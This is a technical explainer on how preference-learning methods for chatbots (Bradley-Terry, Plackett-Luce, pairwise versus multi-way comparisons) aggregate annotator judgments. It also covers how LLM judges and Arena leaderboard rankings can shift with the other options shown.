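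One can also argue that the Borda order is desirable in itself. Maskin's *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* defends it as a way to account for how strongly people feel. Halpern and colleagues note that it favors responses with broad support over divisive ones, which may suit a chatbot that serves everyone, though critics complain that it favors bland ones. But both arguments depend on which responses are in the pool, and would be more persuasive if someone had chosen the pool to represent the serious alternatives.

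### Training on majority votes

Some developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice, which changes the voting rule. Each pair now counts as a complete win for one side, so if all pairs are equally common, a response's Borda score is the share of opponents it beats by a majority. Ranking by that share is Copeland's rule. In the running example, A beats two opponents, B beats one and C beats none, so A comes first.

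With majority labels, a Condorcet winner stays first in any pool because it beats every other response, so each of the others has at least one loss. The drawback is that a 51 to 49 majority counts the same as a unanimous one.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, use this connection to explain why the standard method works well despite the problems theorists have found in it. They point out that developers usually ask only one person to label each comparison, because asking two would double the cost. If every pair of responses has one label, each win rate in the data is 0 or 1, and ordinary Bradley-Terry training already follows Copeland's rule. They prove that training then gives the top score to the Condorcet winner if there is one, and reproduces the whole majority ranking if majorities produce one.

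The weakness is that the "majority" on each pair is one person. If a different random annotator labels each of the three pairs in the running example, A wins both its comparisons only 36 percent of the time. B comes first 40 percent of the time, and in the remaining 24 percent the labels form a cycle and all three responses tie. So A is less likely to come first than B, even though most people prefer A to each of the others. If one annotator labels all three pairs, A comes first 60 percent of the time, which is the chance of picking someone who likes A best. Collecting three independent labels per pair helps only a little, with A first 42 percent of the time and B 35 percent.

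The result also applies to each prompt separately, whereas a reward model learns from many prompts at once. Suppose thousands of prompts each have a direct answer, a cautious one and a clumsy, cautious one, with one label per pair. A network that learns what these prompts have in common will learn that direct answers beat cautious ones 60 percent of the time and that cautious answers always beat clumsy, cautious ones. Those are the original win rates, and fitting them produces the Borda order again. The result therefore holds best for a network that memorizes the labels for each prompt, which is not what developers want.

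Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majority rule in practice "largely incidental" because it results from a limited budget. They recommend majority labels if developers start collecting several opinions per pair. A simpler explanation for the method's success may be that annotators agree on most of what they judge. Where they agree, the Borda and majority winners are usually the same.

Even if every label recorded the majority's preference, those preferences could form circles. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that scores can reproduce every majority preference if and only if there are no circles. In the paper's model, each of three or more annotators ranks the responses at random, with some responses more likely to rank high than others. As the number of responses grows, the probability of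 at least one circle approaches one and the probability of a Condorcet winner approaches zero.

These results probably overstate the trouble circles cause. A circle counts even if it is among three paraphrases near the bottom of the list, where it would hardly affect what the model writes. Real annotators also agree with each other more than random rankings do. But even when there are no circles, training may not find scores that agree with every majority, although such scores exist. In the running example, any scores that put A above B and B above C would do so, but Bradley-Terry training on all the individual choices still puts B first once C is common enough.

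## What goes wrong when people choose among three or more responses?

When people pick a favorite from three or more responses, near-copies of a popular response split its supporters. The usual training formula then gives each copy too low a score, and a response that fewer people want can rank first. Pairwise training has a different weakness. It ranks responses by Borda score, so adding a worse copy of a response helps the original.

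The usual formula extends the Bradley-Terry model to larger sets. If S is the set on offer, then

P(y chosen from S) = e^(r(y)) / (sum of e^(r(z)) over every z in S)

With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Dividing the probability of x by the probability of y cancels the sum and leaves e^(r(x) − r(y)), which doesn't depend on what else S contains. This independence is Luce's condition, so any model that uses the formula satisfies the condition, whatever scores it learns. For complete rankings, the Plackett-Luce model applies the formula repeatedly, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains, first to the top choice from the whole set, then to the second choice from what remains, and so on.

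Xu and colleagues illustrate the assumption behind the formula with a language model that suggests dinner recipes. Each recipe has a base score, each person adds a random personal bonus to each recipe, and the recipe with the highest total wins. The formula follows if the bonuses are independent and come from the Gumbel distribution, a particular bell-shaped curve. Independence is implausible for near-copies. In the pet example, someone who gives "cat" a large bonus will give "feline" a large one too.

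Debreu raised this objection in 1960, in a review of Luce's book, using the example of the Beethoven and Debussy recordings. Economists now usually use buses instead, and Blavatskyy (2023) calls it the red-bus blue-bus example. In *Nested logit*, Bierlaire has commuters choose between a car and a bus that take equally long, when only travel time matters, so half of them should drive. But if we count red and blue buses as separate options, the formula predicts a third for each option, as it did for the three pet messages. The predicted share of drivers falls from a half to a third, even though the buses differ only in color.

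The classic fix, nested logit, puts similar options into groups. Commuters first choose between car and bus, then choose a bus color, and Luce's condition holds only within each step. But someone has to supply the groups. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that the number of statistical tests needed to discover them from data grows at least as fast as the square of the number of options, which is a lot of tests when the options are chatbot responses.

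### When the popular answer is also the common one

Xu and colleagues' main example has the same arithmetic as the contest that "dog" won because "feline" split the cat lovers. Suppose 60 percent of people want direct messages and 40 percent want cautious ones. Every annotator sees two equally good direct responses and one cautious one, so the direct responses get 30 percent each and the cautious one gets 40 percent.

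With enough data, the fitted scores reproduce these shares, so the cautious response scores higher than either direct one by ln(0.4/0.3), or about 0.29. With only one response of each type, the direct one would have scored higher by the usual 0.41.

As with pairwise training, the damage depends on the value of β in the formula for the final training step. Suppose the original model is equally likely to write each of the three responses. With β = 1, the trained model reproduces the annotators' shares and gives a direct answer 60 percent of the time, which seems fair. With β = 10, it gives the cautious answer 90 percent of the time.

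In practice the sets vary, because developers sample them from a model. Let z be the share of direct responses in the comparison pool, p the share of people who want a direct response, and n the number of responses in each set. A set with only one type in it reveals nothing about which type people prefer. In a mixed set, people choose a direct response with probability p. If both types had the same score, the formula would predict that people choose direct responses in proportion to how many there are. So when people choose them less often than that, the fit has to give them the lower score. Xu and colleagues prove that this happens when

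p < (z − zⁿ) / (1 − zⁿ − (1 − z)ⁿ)

The right-hand side is the average share of direct responses in mixed sets. For pairs it is one half, so the majority wins, as it should. For sets of three it simplifies to (1 + z)/3. The table shows how much support the direct type needs to get the higher score.

| Responses per set | Pool 50% direct | Pool 80% direct | Pool 90% direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
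| 3 | 50% | 60% | 63% |
| 4 | 50% | 66% | 71% |
| 10 | 50% | 78% | 85% |

As the sets grow, the required support approaches z, so the share of people who favor a type of response has to exceed that type's share of the pool. This penalizes a model for already writing mostly what people want. Chen and colleagues found that when people compare pairs, the majority's favorite stays in first place if it makes up most of the pool.

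Xu and colleagues simulated a population with 60 percent support for the first type and a model that wrote that type 80 percent of the time. With enough data, models trained on pairs consistently wrote the first type, while models trained on larger sets consistently wrote the second. The same happened with direct preference optimization (DPO). The switch was so complete partly because, in their setup, the weight on reward grows with the number of comparisons while the penalty for drifting from the original model stays fixed, so with unlimited data even a tiny gap in scores determines which type the model writes.

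Collecting new sets from each new model would limit the damage. With sets of three and 60 percent of people preferring direct responses, those responses score higher whenever they make up less than 80 percent of the pool. If each round of training changed the model only slightly, their share would settle near 80 percent.

Xu and colleagues also tried this with real chatbot responses to one prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to give a short answer and GPT-4 a more informative one. The researchers simulated annotators by asking GPT-4 to pick its favorite response, telling it 70 percent of the time that it wanted to learn more and 30 percent of the time that it wanted a concise answer. The simulated annotators chose a GPT-4 response about 70 percent of the time, no matter how many GPT-4 responses they were offered.

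One reward model learned from 800 pairs, each with one response from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4. Another learned from 800 sets, each with one response from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. On 1,000 new pairs, the first model predicted the annotators' choice about 70 percent of the time. The second was right less than half the time because it tended to score the GPT-3.5 responses higher.

In the sets of four, each GPT-4 response won about 23 percent of the choices on average, compared with 30 percent for the single GPT-3.5 response. With this design, GPT-4 needed support from more than 75 percent of the annotators to come out ahead, so the theory predicts no reversal at 80 percent. The experiment confirms that a neural reward model can go wrong in the way the arithmetic predicts. It is weak evidence about how often this happens, because it used one prompt, simulated annotators and a deliberately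 uneven mix of responses from two long-outdated models.

The flaw is also at its worst when people are indifferent between responses of the same type. If everyone who wanted a direct answer preferred the same one of the two, it would get all 60 percent and win. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the flaw is not pronounced in the most common method, which uses pairs. They warn about larger sets, which arise naturally when, for example, a customer service agent picks one of several suggested replies.

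### When a model's own probabilities serve as scores

Xu and colleagues found a separate problem in methods that score a response by the language model's probability of writing it. This problem occurs even when people choose between only two responses. Their main example is inclusive learning, which aims for a model whose output reflects the range of people's preferences. If 60 percent of people want a direct answer, the model should give one 60 percent of the time.

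When annotators compare one direct wording with one cautious wording, the direct one wins by 60 to 40. Training therefore makes each direct wording 1.5 times as likely as each cautious wording. If there are ten equivalent direct wordings and M equivalent cautious ones, the direct wordings have a combined weight of 10 × 1.5 = 15 and the cautious ones a combined weight of M. The chance of a direct answer is then

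15 / (15 + M)

This gives the intended 60 percent when M is 10, but only 13 percent when M is 100 and 1.5 percent when M is 1,000. Sequence likelihood calibration, a related method that trains the model to make preferred responses more probable than rejected ones by some margin, fails in the same way.

Xu and colleagues infer that such methods favor long answers, because an idea that takes a thousand words to express has many more equivalent wordings than one that takes ten. They didn't test this prediction, and their proof assumes that all wordings of the same type are equally likely, which is far from true of real text.

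DPO avoids the problem when annotators compare pairs, because it scores a response by how much training has raised its probability compared with the original model. If the original model splits the probability of a cautious answer among M wordings, each wording starts out unlikely, and M cancels out of the comparison.

### What a third option reveals about disagreement

Later work has tried to replace the assumption that causes this problem. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues study the correlated probit model, in which the values that people attach to the options follow a multivariate normal distribution. This allows the values of options such as "cat" and "feline" to rise and fall together from person to person. MIT News' *When it comes to predicting people's preferences* traces this family of models to a 1927 paper, "A law of comparative judgment".

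Pairwise comparisons can't reveal the correlations. In this model, the share of people who prefer x to y is

P(x beats y) = Φ((m(x) − m(y)) / s(x, y))

where m is an option's average value, s(x, y) is how much the difference between x and y varies across people, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. Pairs reveal only the ratio inside the brackets. A large average advantage with a lot of disagreement looks the same as a small advantage with little disagreement.

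The clearest case is when all the averages are equal, because every pair then splits evenly whatever the correlations. In the pet example, every pair among "dog", "cat" and "feline" splits 50 to 50. So does every pair among "dog", "cat" and "rabbit", if people like the three animals equally. The two cases differ only when people choose among all three responses. "Dog" then gets half the choices in the first case, with a quarter each for "cat" and "feline", while each animal gets a third in the second.

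Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that with three or more options, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations fit the same pairwise results. They also prove that asking people for their favorite of three resolves the ambiguity, apart from changes of scale that affect nobody's choices. The first step is to work out by subtraction how common each ranking is. Everyone who prefers "cat" to "feline" either likes "cat" best of the three or ranks them dog, cat, feline. Half of people prefer "cat" to "feline" and a quarter pick "cat" from all three, so the remaining quarter must rank them dog, cat, feline. The frequencies of all the rankings then determine the averages and correlations.

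Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, likewise argue that developers need preferences over three responses to identify hidden groups of annotators. Even a third response may not show whether annotators care about the choice. When people split evenly between "cat" and "feline", half may prefer each word, or nobody may care and the form may have forced them to pick one. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that no statistical method can distinguish these cases using only anonymous two-way choices. Letting annotators decline to choose would help distinguish them.

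These limits apply when nobody records who made which comparison. Someone who compares "dog" with "cat" and later "dog" with "feline" will tend to answer the same way both times. If a developer knows that both answers came from the same person, their agreement is evidence that "cat" and "feline" are near-copies.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested whether their model could predict, from a person's ranking of four options, which of two others that person would prefer. On artificial data with strong correlations and equal averages, the model was right 79 percent of the time when trained on choices among three options. The standard formula and a correlated model trained on pairs both did no better than chance.

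The gains on real data were much smaller. In a survey where every participant ranked the same kinds of sushi, the correlated model reached 68 percent accuracy when trained on choices among three and 65 percent when trained on pairs, compared with 66 percent for the standard formula. On the other data, which covered films, jokes and a wider range of sushi, its accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the standard formula's. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues attribute this to large differences in average popularity, which the standard formula already captures.

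Correlations mattered more when choosing a short menu for everyone. For a menu of two kinds of sushi, the standard formula picked fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which appeal to much the same people. The correlated model replaced the fatty tuna with sea urchin, which people either love or hate, and more people then found their favorite on the menu. But all the models picked fatty tuna for a menu of one, which is the comparable case for a chatbot that gives each user a single answer and has no information about that user.

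It is also unclear whether the method could handle chatbot responses. Each prompt-response pair counts as a separate option, and the number of judgments required grows with the square of the number of options. A model could instead learn from features of the text, but when Cherapanamjeri and colleagues described films by their features, the correlated model was no more accurate than the standard formula. Their guarantee also requires every possible ranking of any three options to occur with some minimum frequency, and it weakens rapidly as that minimum falls. The running example fails this requirement because nobody ranks C above B.

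### Splitting a choice or a ranking into pairs

Developers can avoid fitting a formula to whole sets of responses by converting the feedback into pairs. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, splitting each annotator's ranking of K responses into K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* that if the Plackett-Luce model is correct, fitting the pairs and fitting the whole rankings both converge to the true scores. Fitting the whole rankings makes better use of the data.

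When the model is wrong, the two methods can converge to different answers. Xu and colleagues suggest splitting as a rough remedy but warn that it may have its own flaws. Whether it works depends on what annotators report and which pairs the developer keeps.

The table compares the options in two cases, assuming unlimited data. In the first, every set contains two equally good direct answers and one cautious answer. In the second, every set contains A, B and C from the running example, where C is a clumsy version of the cautious answer B. In both cases, 60 percent of people prefer a direct answer to the good cautious one, so every entry should be 60 percent.

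| Feedback and how the developer uses it | Predicted share preferring direct, with a second direct answer | Predicted share preferring direct, with a clumsy cautious answer |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs | 60% | 42% |
| Favorite of three, fitted whole | 43% | 60% |
| Favorite paired with each of the others | 43% | 60% |
| Favorite paired with least favorite | 60% | 0% |
| Full ranking, fitted whole | 67% | 38% |
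| Full ranking, split into all pairs | 60% | 42% |

None of these methods gets both cases right.

If annotators name only a favorite, near-copies still divide the vote after each choice is split into pairwise comparisons. Someone who picks the first direct answer also prefers the second direct answer to the cautious one, but the data don't include that preference. Each direct answer therefore wins 30 comparisons against the cautious one for every 40 it loses. Full rankings include the missing comparisons, so splitting them into pairs restores the 60 to 40 majority for each direct answer.

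Fitting the Plackett-Luce model to full rankings causes the opposite error. An annotator who wants a direct answer ranks both direct answers above the cautious one, which the model treats as two separate choices in favor of directness. An annotator who wants the cautious answer ranks it first, which counts as only one choice in favor of caution, because their second choice is between the two direct answers. The direct type would therefore come out ahead with support from only 45 percent of annotators.

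Splitting full rankings into pairs still has the weakness of pairwise training. In the running example, it produces the same Borda order as before, with B on top. Asking only for favorites works better in that example because nobody picks C, so including C doesn't change the result.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows this weakness without using a copy. Half the users value two responses at 6 and 1, and the other half value them at 3 and 9. The second response has the higher average and a slightly higher Borda score. Adding a third response that everyone values at 2 moves the first response ahead, with a Borda score of 0.62 to the second's 0.55, though neither group likes the third response best. If the same users picked a favorite from all three according to the standard formula, the second response would stay narrowly ahead.

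Many developers now sample N responses, have a judge pick the best one, and pair it with either a random one of the other responses or the worst one. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) finds that the reward a model learns from such pairs depends on which comparisons the data contain as well as on the quality of the chosen response. With unlimited data, when the rejected response is picked at random, the learned reward is the same as if the chosen response were paired with each of the others.

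The 0 percent in the table shows how much pair selection can matter when annotators disagree. In the running example, the 60 annotators who like A best like C least, so they contribute only the pair "A beats C". The other 40 contribute "B beats A". The data therefore compares A with B only when B wins, and further training keeps widening B's lead. Varying the sets of responses would add other comparisons and make the result less extreme.

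Splitting also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Nine ranked responses yield 36 pairs, but if the responses are all paraphrases of two answers, the annotator may have made only one real judgment. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) shows that under the Plackett-Luce model, a single ranking of K responses can supply K/2 independent comparisons. It also notes that this may be an artifact of the model, since one person is unlikely to judge several copies of the same two items independently.

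## How often does a judgment between two AI responses depend on the others shown?

In the reward-model examples so far, the reversals came from the way training combined annotators' answers. But if seeing C changes how a judge compares A with B, the reversal is already in the labels, and a better way of combining them can't remove it. The most direct test found reversals in 7 to 17 percent of cases. Its judges were language models, which many developers now use in place of human annotators. Its design can't separate the effect of the other responses shown from ordinary randomness.

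Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, ran that test with two Llama 3 models as judges and responses from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts with several responses each. Each judge ranked A, B and C, then A, B and D, with A and B shown in the same positions both times. The researchers counted how often A and B changed order when D replaced C.

| Judge | A and B first in the list | A and B last in the list |
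|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.1% | 13.5% |

Each reversal means that at least one of the two rankings disagrees with how the judge would rank A and B alone. So if the judge's two-way verdict is stable, a third response must overturn it in at least 3.6 to 8.5 percent of cases on average, which is half the reversal rate in the table.

The third response had more effect when it came first. This may be because a language model processes text in order, so the third response can affect how it processes A and B only if it comes before them.

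Because A and B stay in fixed places, position bias can hide menu dependence: a judge that strongly favors whichever response comes first will rank A above B both times. Both judges date from 2024, and current ones may do better, as the larger of the two did better than the smaller.

### Why a reversal rate needs a baseline

Tripathi and colleagues report no repeat runs on the same menu, so we don't know how often the judges would have reversed A and B if they had ranked A, B and C twice. Suppose a judge puts A above B with probability p, whatever the third response is. Two independent runs then disagree with probability

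2p(1 − p)

If p is 0.95, that comes to 9.5 percent, which is within the table's range even though this judge ignores the third response. A judge that is certain about four fifths of pairs and chooses at random on the rest would produce 10 percent.

Repeat runs would show how much of the rate to subtract. Suppose the judge puts A above B with probability p when C is on the menu and q when D is. The chance of disagreement between the two menus, minus the average chance of disagreement between repeat runs on the same menu, works out as

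p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

The excess is the square of the shift, so even a large shift adds few reversals. If swapping C for D lowers the judge's chance of choosing A from 60 to 40 percent, the usual winner changes, but the reversal rate rises only from 48 to 52 percent. A raw reversal rate can therefore mislead by counting noise as menu dependence and by making real shifts look small.

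Some researchers avoid randomness by setting the model's temperature to zero, so it always gives its most likely answer. Repeat runs then agree almost perfectly, and any reversal must come from the change in the text. But a trivial rewording of the instructions might reverse the same close pairs, so the right baseline here is a change that shouldn't matter, such as replacing C with a paraphrase of C.

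*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) reports a preregistered test, with a noise baseline, of Jev, a model that picks one option from a list. Adding an unrelated news topic, which Jev chose with a probability of at most 0.1 percent, typically changed the odds between the correct option and its main rival by 22 to 26 percent. Those odds typically changed by 16 to 19 percent between identical runs, so noise could account for much of the change seen after adding the topic.

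On a set of customer questions to a bank, Jev's top choice changed for 5 to 6 percent of questions when researchers added most kinds of option, and for 15 percent when they added a clone. On contested questions, it changed for 14 to 16 percent with most kinds of option and 31 percent with a clone. The clone figures are hard to interpret because a switch from the original to its copy also counts as a change. Adding an option that resembled the wrong answer took support from that answer and raised the odds of the correct one by about 10 percent, which is the similarity effect. Jev chose among short category labels, so these rates may not apply to judgments of whole responses.

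### Telling menu dependence from position bias and cycles

Position bias is a change of verdict when the same responses appear in a different order. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found that judges from four families of open models reversed their verdict on 55.4 percent of pairs when the two responses swapped places. Random inconsistency alone can't explain this rate. If a judge picked a given response with probability p regardless of order, it would reverse its verdict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50 percent.

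An experiment that varies which options are shown can easily pick up position bias by accident. In *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) had five models rank the four possible answers to each of 1,140 exam questions, then rank them again with one answer removed. On a scale where 100 means the same order, the rankings scored 66 to 81 when a random wrong answer was removed and 50 to 66 when the right one was. Relabeling the four answers with numerals instead of letters gave scores of 87 to 93. Removing an answer seems to change the rankings more than relabeling does, though the scores aren't strictly comparable because one test has three options and the other has four.

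However, removing an answer also moves the later ones up a place, so position bias could explain some of the difference. Ranking the wrong answers to an exam question is also largely guesswork, so the ranking changes easily.

Position bias and noise both affect close pairs most. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six models judge which of two school texts was easier to understand and which of two student essays was better. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict after the order was swapped for 96 percent of the pairs that people had rated furthest apart, but for only 66 percent of the closest pairs. A reversal rate therefore depends heavily on how many close pairs the researchers include.

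Brocai and Becker argue that inconsistency on close pairs does little harm. Across judges, consistency on the furthest pairs correlated closely with how well the final ranking matched human ratings, while consistency on the closest pairs predicted that match poorly. This is reassuring for ranking texts but less so for training, where even a small gap between two responses can matter a great deal.

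Cycles are more closely related to menu dependence. If a judge compares three responses in pairs and its verdicts form a cycle, any ranking of all three must contradict at least one of those verdicts, so a judge with a stable cycle must be menu-dependent. A judge can also be menu-dependent without having a cycle, if its pairwise verdicts change when a third response appears.

Noise can produce apparent cycles too. Tripathi and colleagues found cycles in 10.8 percent of triples for the smaller Llama model and 7.6 percent for the larger one. These rates are close to the reversal rates when A and B came first in the list. Inconsistent verdicts on close pairs could explain both the cycles and the reversals. When Brocai and Becker counted any verdict that changed with the order of the responses as a tie, none of their six judges produced a complete cycle.

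A lack of cycles doesn't make a judge reliable, though. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) point out that a judge could draw a new random ranking for every run and never contradict itself within a run. When they had models prioritize homeless households and emergency patients, a Llama model had the fewest cycles, but a Qwen model gave the most similar rankings across runs.

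There is good evidence that noise around a single ranking can't explain all of this inconsistency. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open models repeatedly compare every pair from sets of 50 items. The items were jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. If each choice came from fixed scores plus independent noise, the results would satisfy strong transitivity, apart from sampling error. The observed violations were larger than those expected under the best-fitting single ranking, even with the prompt wording and the order held fixed.

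The excess was often small. Depending on the model and task, win rates fell short of strong transitivity by an average of 0.02 to 9 percentage points more than expected from noise alone. But some individual cases were striking, such as a cycle in GPT-OSS 20B's choices about whom to sacrifice. It would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

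Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model switches among several consistent rankings, using one each time it answers. If so, the inconsistency resembles disagreement among annotators and need not involve the menu. A model that follows the ranking A, B, C in 60 percent of runs and B, C, A in the other 40 percent violates strong transitivity exactly as the 100 annotators did, although seeing C never changes how it compares A with B. Chawla and colleagues also mention that comparisons may involve several dimensions. If a model weights those dimensions differently in different pairs, its choices do depend on the menu. It is hard to tell from pairwise data alone which explanation is right.

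### Decoys and the choices models make for themselves

Other researchers have tested how language models choose, using experimental designs that psychologists use on people. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) borrowed Huber and colleagues' decoy experiment. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found an attraction effect when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose between job candidates. The effect depended on the occupation and on how the decoy compared with the other candidates. With the first decoy tested, GPT-4 showed no effect when hiring a mechanical engineer.

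Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models on investment portfolios. Each model chose between two portfolios, described by their expected return and their risk, and then chose again with a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others on both counts. If D is the change in the log of the odds between the original two, the index of independence is

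2 / (1 + e^|D|)

An index of 1 means that the model satisfied Luce's condition. After a correction for position bias, the average index ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B. The odds change by a factor of about 1.2 at an index of 0.92, a factor of 3 at 0.5, and a factor of about 15 at 0.12.

Even a 15-fold change in the odds doesn't necessarily reverse a preference. If the odds in favor of a portfolio fall from 1,500:1 to 100:1, the model still picks it almost every time. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' order of preference was fairly stable and that the shifts affected choices only when a model was nearly indifferent.

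Decisiveness also lowers a model's index. Buchanan and Foster trained three otherwise identical versions of Llama 3.1 8B to respond more or less sharply to differences in value. Doubling the sharpness lowered the index from 0.95 to 0.86, and doubling it again lowered the index to 0.50. Gemma 4 is the most decisive of the models, which may explain much of its low score.

The researchers read the open models' odds directly from each model's internal scores, so run-to-run noise can't explain those results. For the OpenAI and Anthropic models, they estimated the odds from 50 queries per three-option menu, and sampling error alone would pull the index below 1.

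In the same study, position bias was stronger when the options were closer. The seven open models never chose by position when one portfolio was plainly better, but they did so in 14 percent of comparisons that traded return against risk and in 42 percent of those between portfolios of equal estimated value. The main tests required an immediate one-word answer. When four of the models explained their reasoning first, their position bias grew.

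A menu effect is also different from an effect of how the choice is described. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, offered models the same two products each time and changed only the description of the purchase. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the description suggested pleasure rather than practicality. Because the menu never changed, this result is not evidence for or against menu independence.

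### Scoring responses one at a time

A judge that scores each response separately can't be influenced by the others, because it doesn't see them. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) notes that most reward models work this way. Once trained, such a model gives responses A and B the same scores whether or not there is a third response, C. C can affect those scores only through the comparisons used in training.

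Tripathi and colleagues' main experiment also favors separate scores, because they were less sensitive to changes in style. Four open models judged pairs of responses from MT-Bench, a set of test conversations. Another model then rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, without changing its factual content. Pairwise verdicts flipped in about 35 percent of cases, compared with about 9 percent for verdicts based on separate scores.

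This isn't menu dependence, because the judge compares two responses both times and one of them has changed. A judge could favor confident prose even if its opinion of A and B never depended on C. The result does suggest that comparing responses side by side magnifies small differences in style. When Tripathi and colleagues used pairs that followed their formatting instructions equally well, separate scores tied in 85 to 93 percent of cases, while direct comparisons tied in only 2 to 7 percent. A tie was the right answer for those pairs, but separate scoring produces ties so often that it may also miss real differences.

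An AI judge's separate scores for two responses often conflict with its direct comparison of them. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song et al., 2025) found such conflicts in 23.3 percent of pairs judged by Llama 3.1 70B. Much of this was probably rounding, because the model scored on a five-point scale and every pair with tied scores but a clear winner in the comparison counted as a conflict. Using a finer scale, averaging over the scores the model might have given, and settling close comparisons in a better way cut the rate to 14.9 percent. Menu dependence could explain some of the remaining conflicts, since the judge saw one response when scoring and two when comparing, but noise would also contribute.

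*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues that a judge's criteria shift with the pair it is comparing. When the judge instead wrote one list of criteria for each question and applied it to every pair, its verdicts became substantially more consistent. This result fits the paper's explanation, but a written list might also help simply by reducing random variation in the judge's verdicts.

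### How to run the test on people

Bansal, Dang and Grover, cited by Tripathi and colleagues, found conflicts between ratings and rankings from human annotators as well as from models. These conflicts are ambiguous in the same way as Wang and colleagues' figure. The decoy experiments with consumer goods better isolate the effect of the other options shown, but most involve products that people can assess in seconds.

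A public dataset would allow a proper test if similar annotators had judged the same A and B in at least two randomly assigned menus. The human judgments in MT-Bench don't allow this because annotators saw only two responses at a time. Nor does a dataset in which annotators rank one fixed set of responses per prompt, because each pair appears in only one menu. Splitting those rankings into pairs doesn't help, since nobody judged the pairs on their own.

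The missing experiment is fairly simple. For each of several hundred prompts, researchers would prepare two responses, A and B, and a worse version of each. They would randomly assign each annotator to see A and B alone, with the worse A, or with the worse B, and would show the responses in random order. Every annotator would say which of A and B is better, because asking only for a favorite wouldn't reveal this when someone picked the third response.

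The main result would be the share who prefer A when the worse version of A is present, minus the share who prefer A when the worse version of B is present. An attraction effect would make this difference positive, a repulsion effect would make it negative, and random error wouldn't push it in either direction. When opinion is evenly split, detecting a difference of 5 percentage points takes about 1,600 independent judgments per menu by the usual statistical standards, and 10 points takes about 400. Some annotators should also judge the same menu again a few weeks later, to show how often judgments reverse through noise alone.

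The worse versions must not contain any facts missing from A and B, or annotators might change their minds for a good reason, as in the ibuprofen example. Asking some annotators to compare A and B again after the third response is removed would help catch such cases. The same design would work for model judges at very little cost, with repeated sampling in place of the later session.

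## Do chatbot leaderboards reorder when models are added or removed?

Chatbot leaderboards can reorder when models are added or removed. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) took 57,477 votes comparing 64 chatbots, deleted every vote involving one chatbot, and recalculated the scores. Of the other 63 models, 28 changed position, one by ten places. The researchers chose to delete the model they expected to matter most, so removing a typical model would probably have less effect.

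The votes came from Arena, the best-known public leaderboard. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later renamed LMArena, then Arena. By June 2026, it had collected more than 82 million votes.

### How votes become scores

On Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count toward the ranking.

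The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to these votes, with each chatbot as an option. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains that a tie counts as half a win for each side. The site then rescales and shifts the scores to give figures such as 1,100, which does not change their order. If the scale follows the usual chess convention, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 percent of the time.

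The fit can also include features of the answers. Arena estimates how much voters favor longer answers and answers with more headings, bold text and lists, so that a model's score reflects how it would do against an opponent with the same style. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a page on a site that tracks leaderboards, lists the style-controlled ranking as the default view in October 2026. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* also controlled for emotional tone and emoji. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7 rose.

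In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into contests between two models. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes corrections for two biases in these votes. People favored the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the chat.

All these corrections can change the ranking, but the changes aren't rank reversals because the set of models stays the same. They also don't prevent rank reversal, since the fit still gives each chatbot a single score that depends on its results against all the others.

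### Ranking two models through a third

Suppose model X wins 55 percent of its battles with model Y. Against a third model, Z, X wins 60 percent and Y wins 75 percent, perhaps because Z is a slightly weaker release of Y. The site has collected 100 votes on X against Y, 1,000 on X against Z, and 1,000 on Y against Z.

| | Y's score minus X's | Predicted share of battles Y wins against X |
|---|---|---|
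| Every vote counts equally | 0.53 | 63% |
| Every pairing counts equally | 0.07 | 52% |
| Z deleted | −0.20 | 45% |

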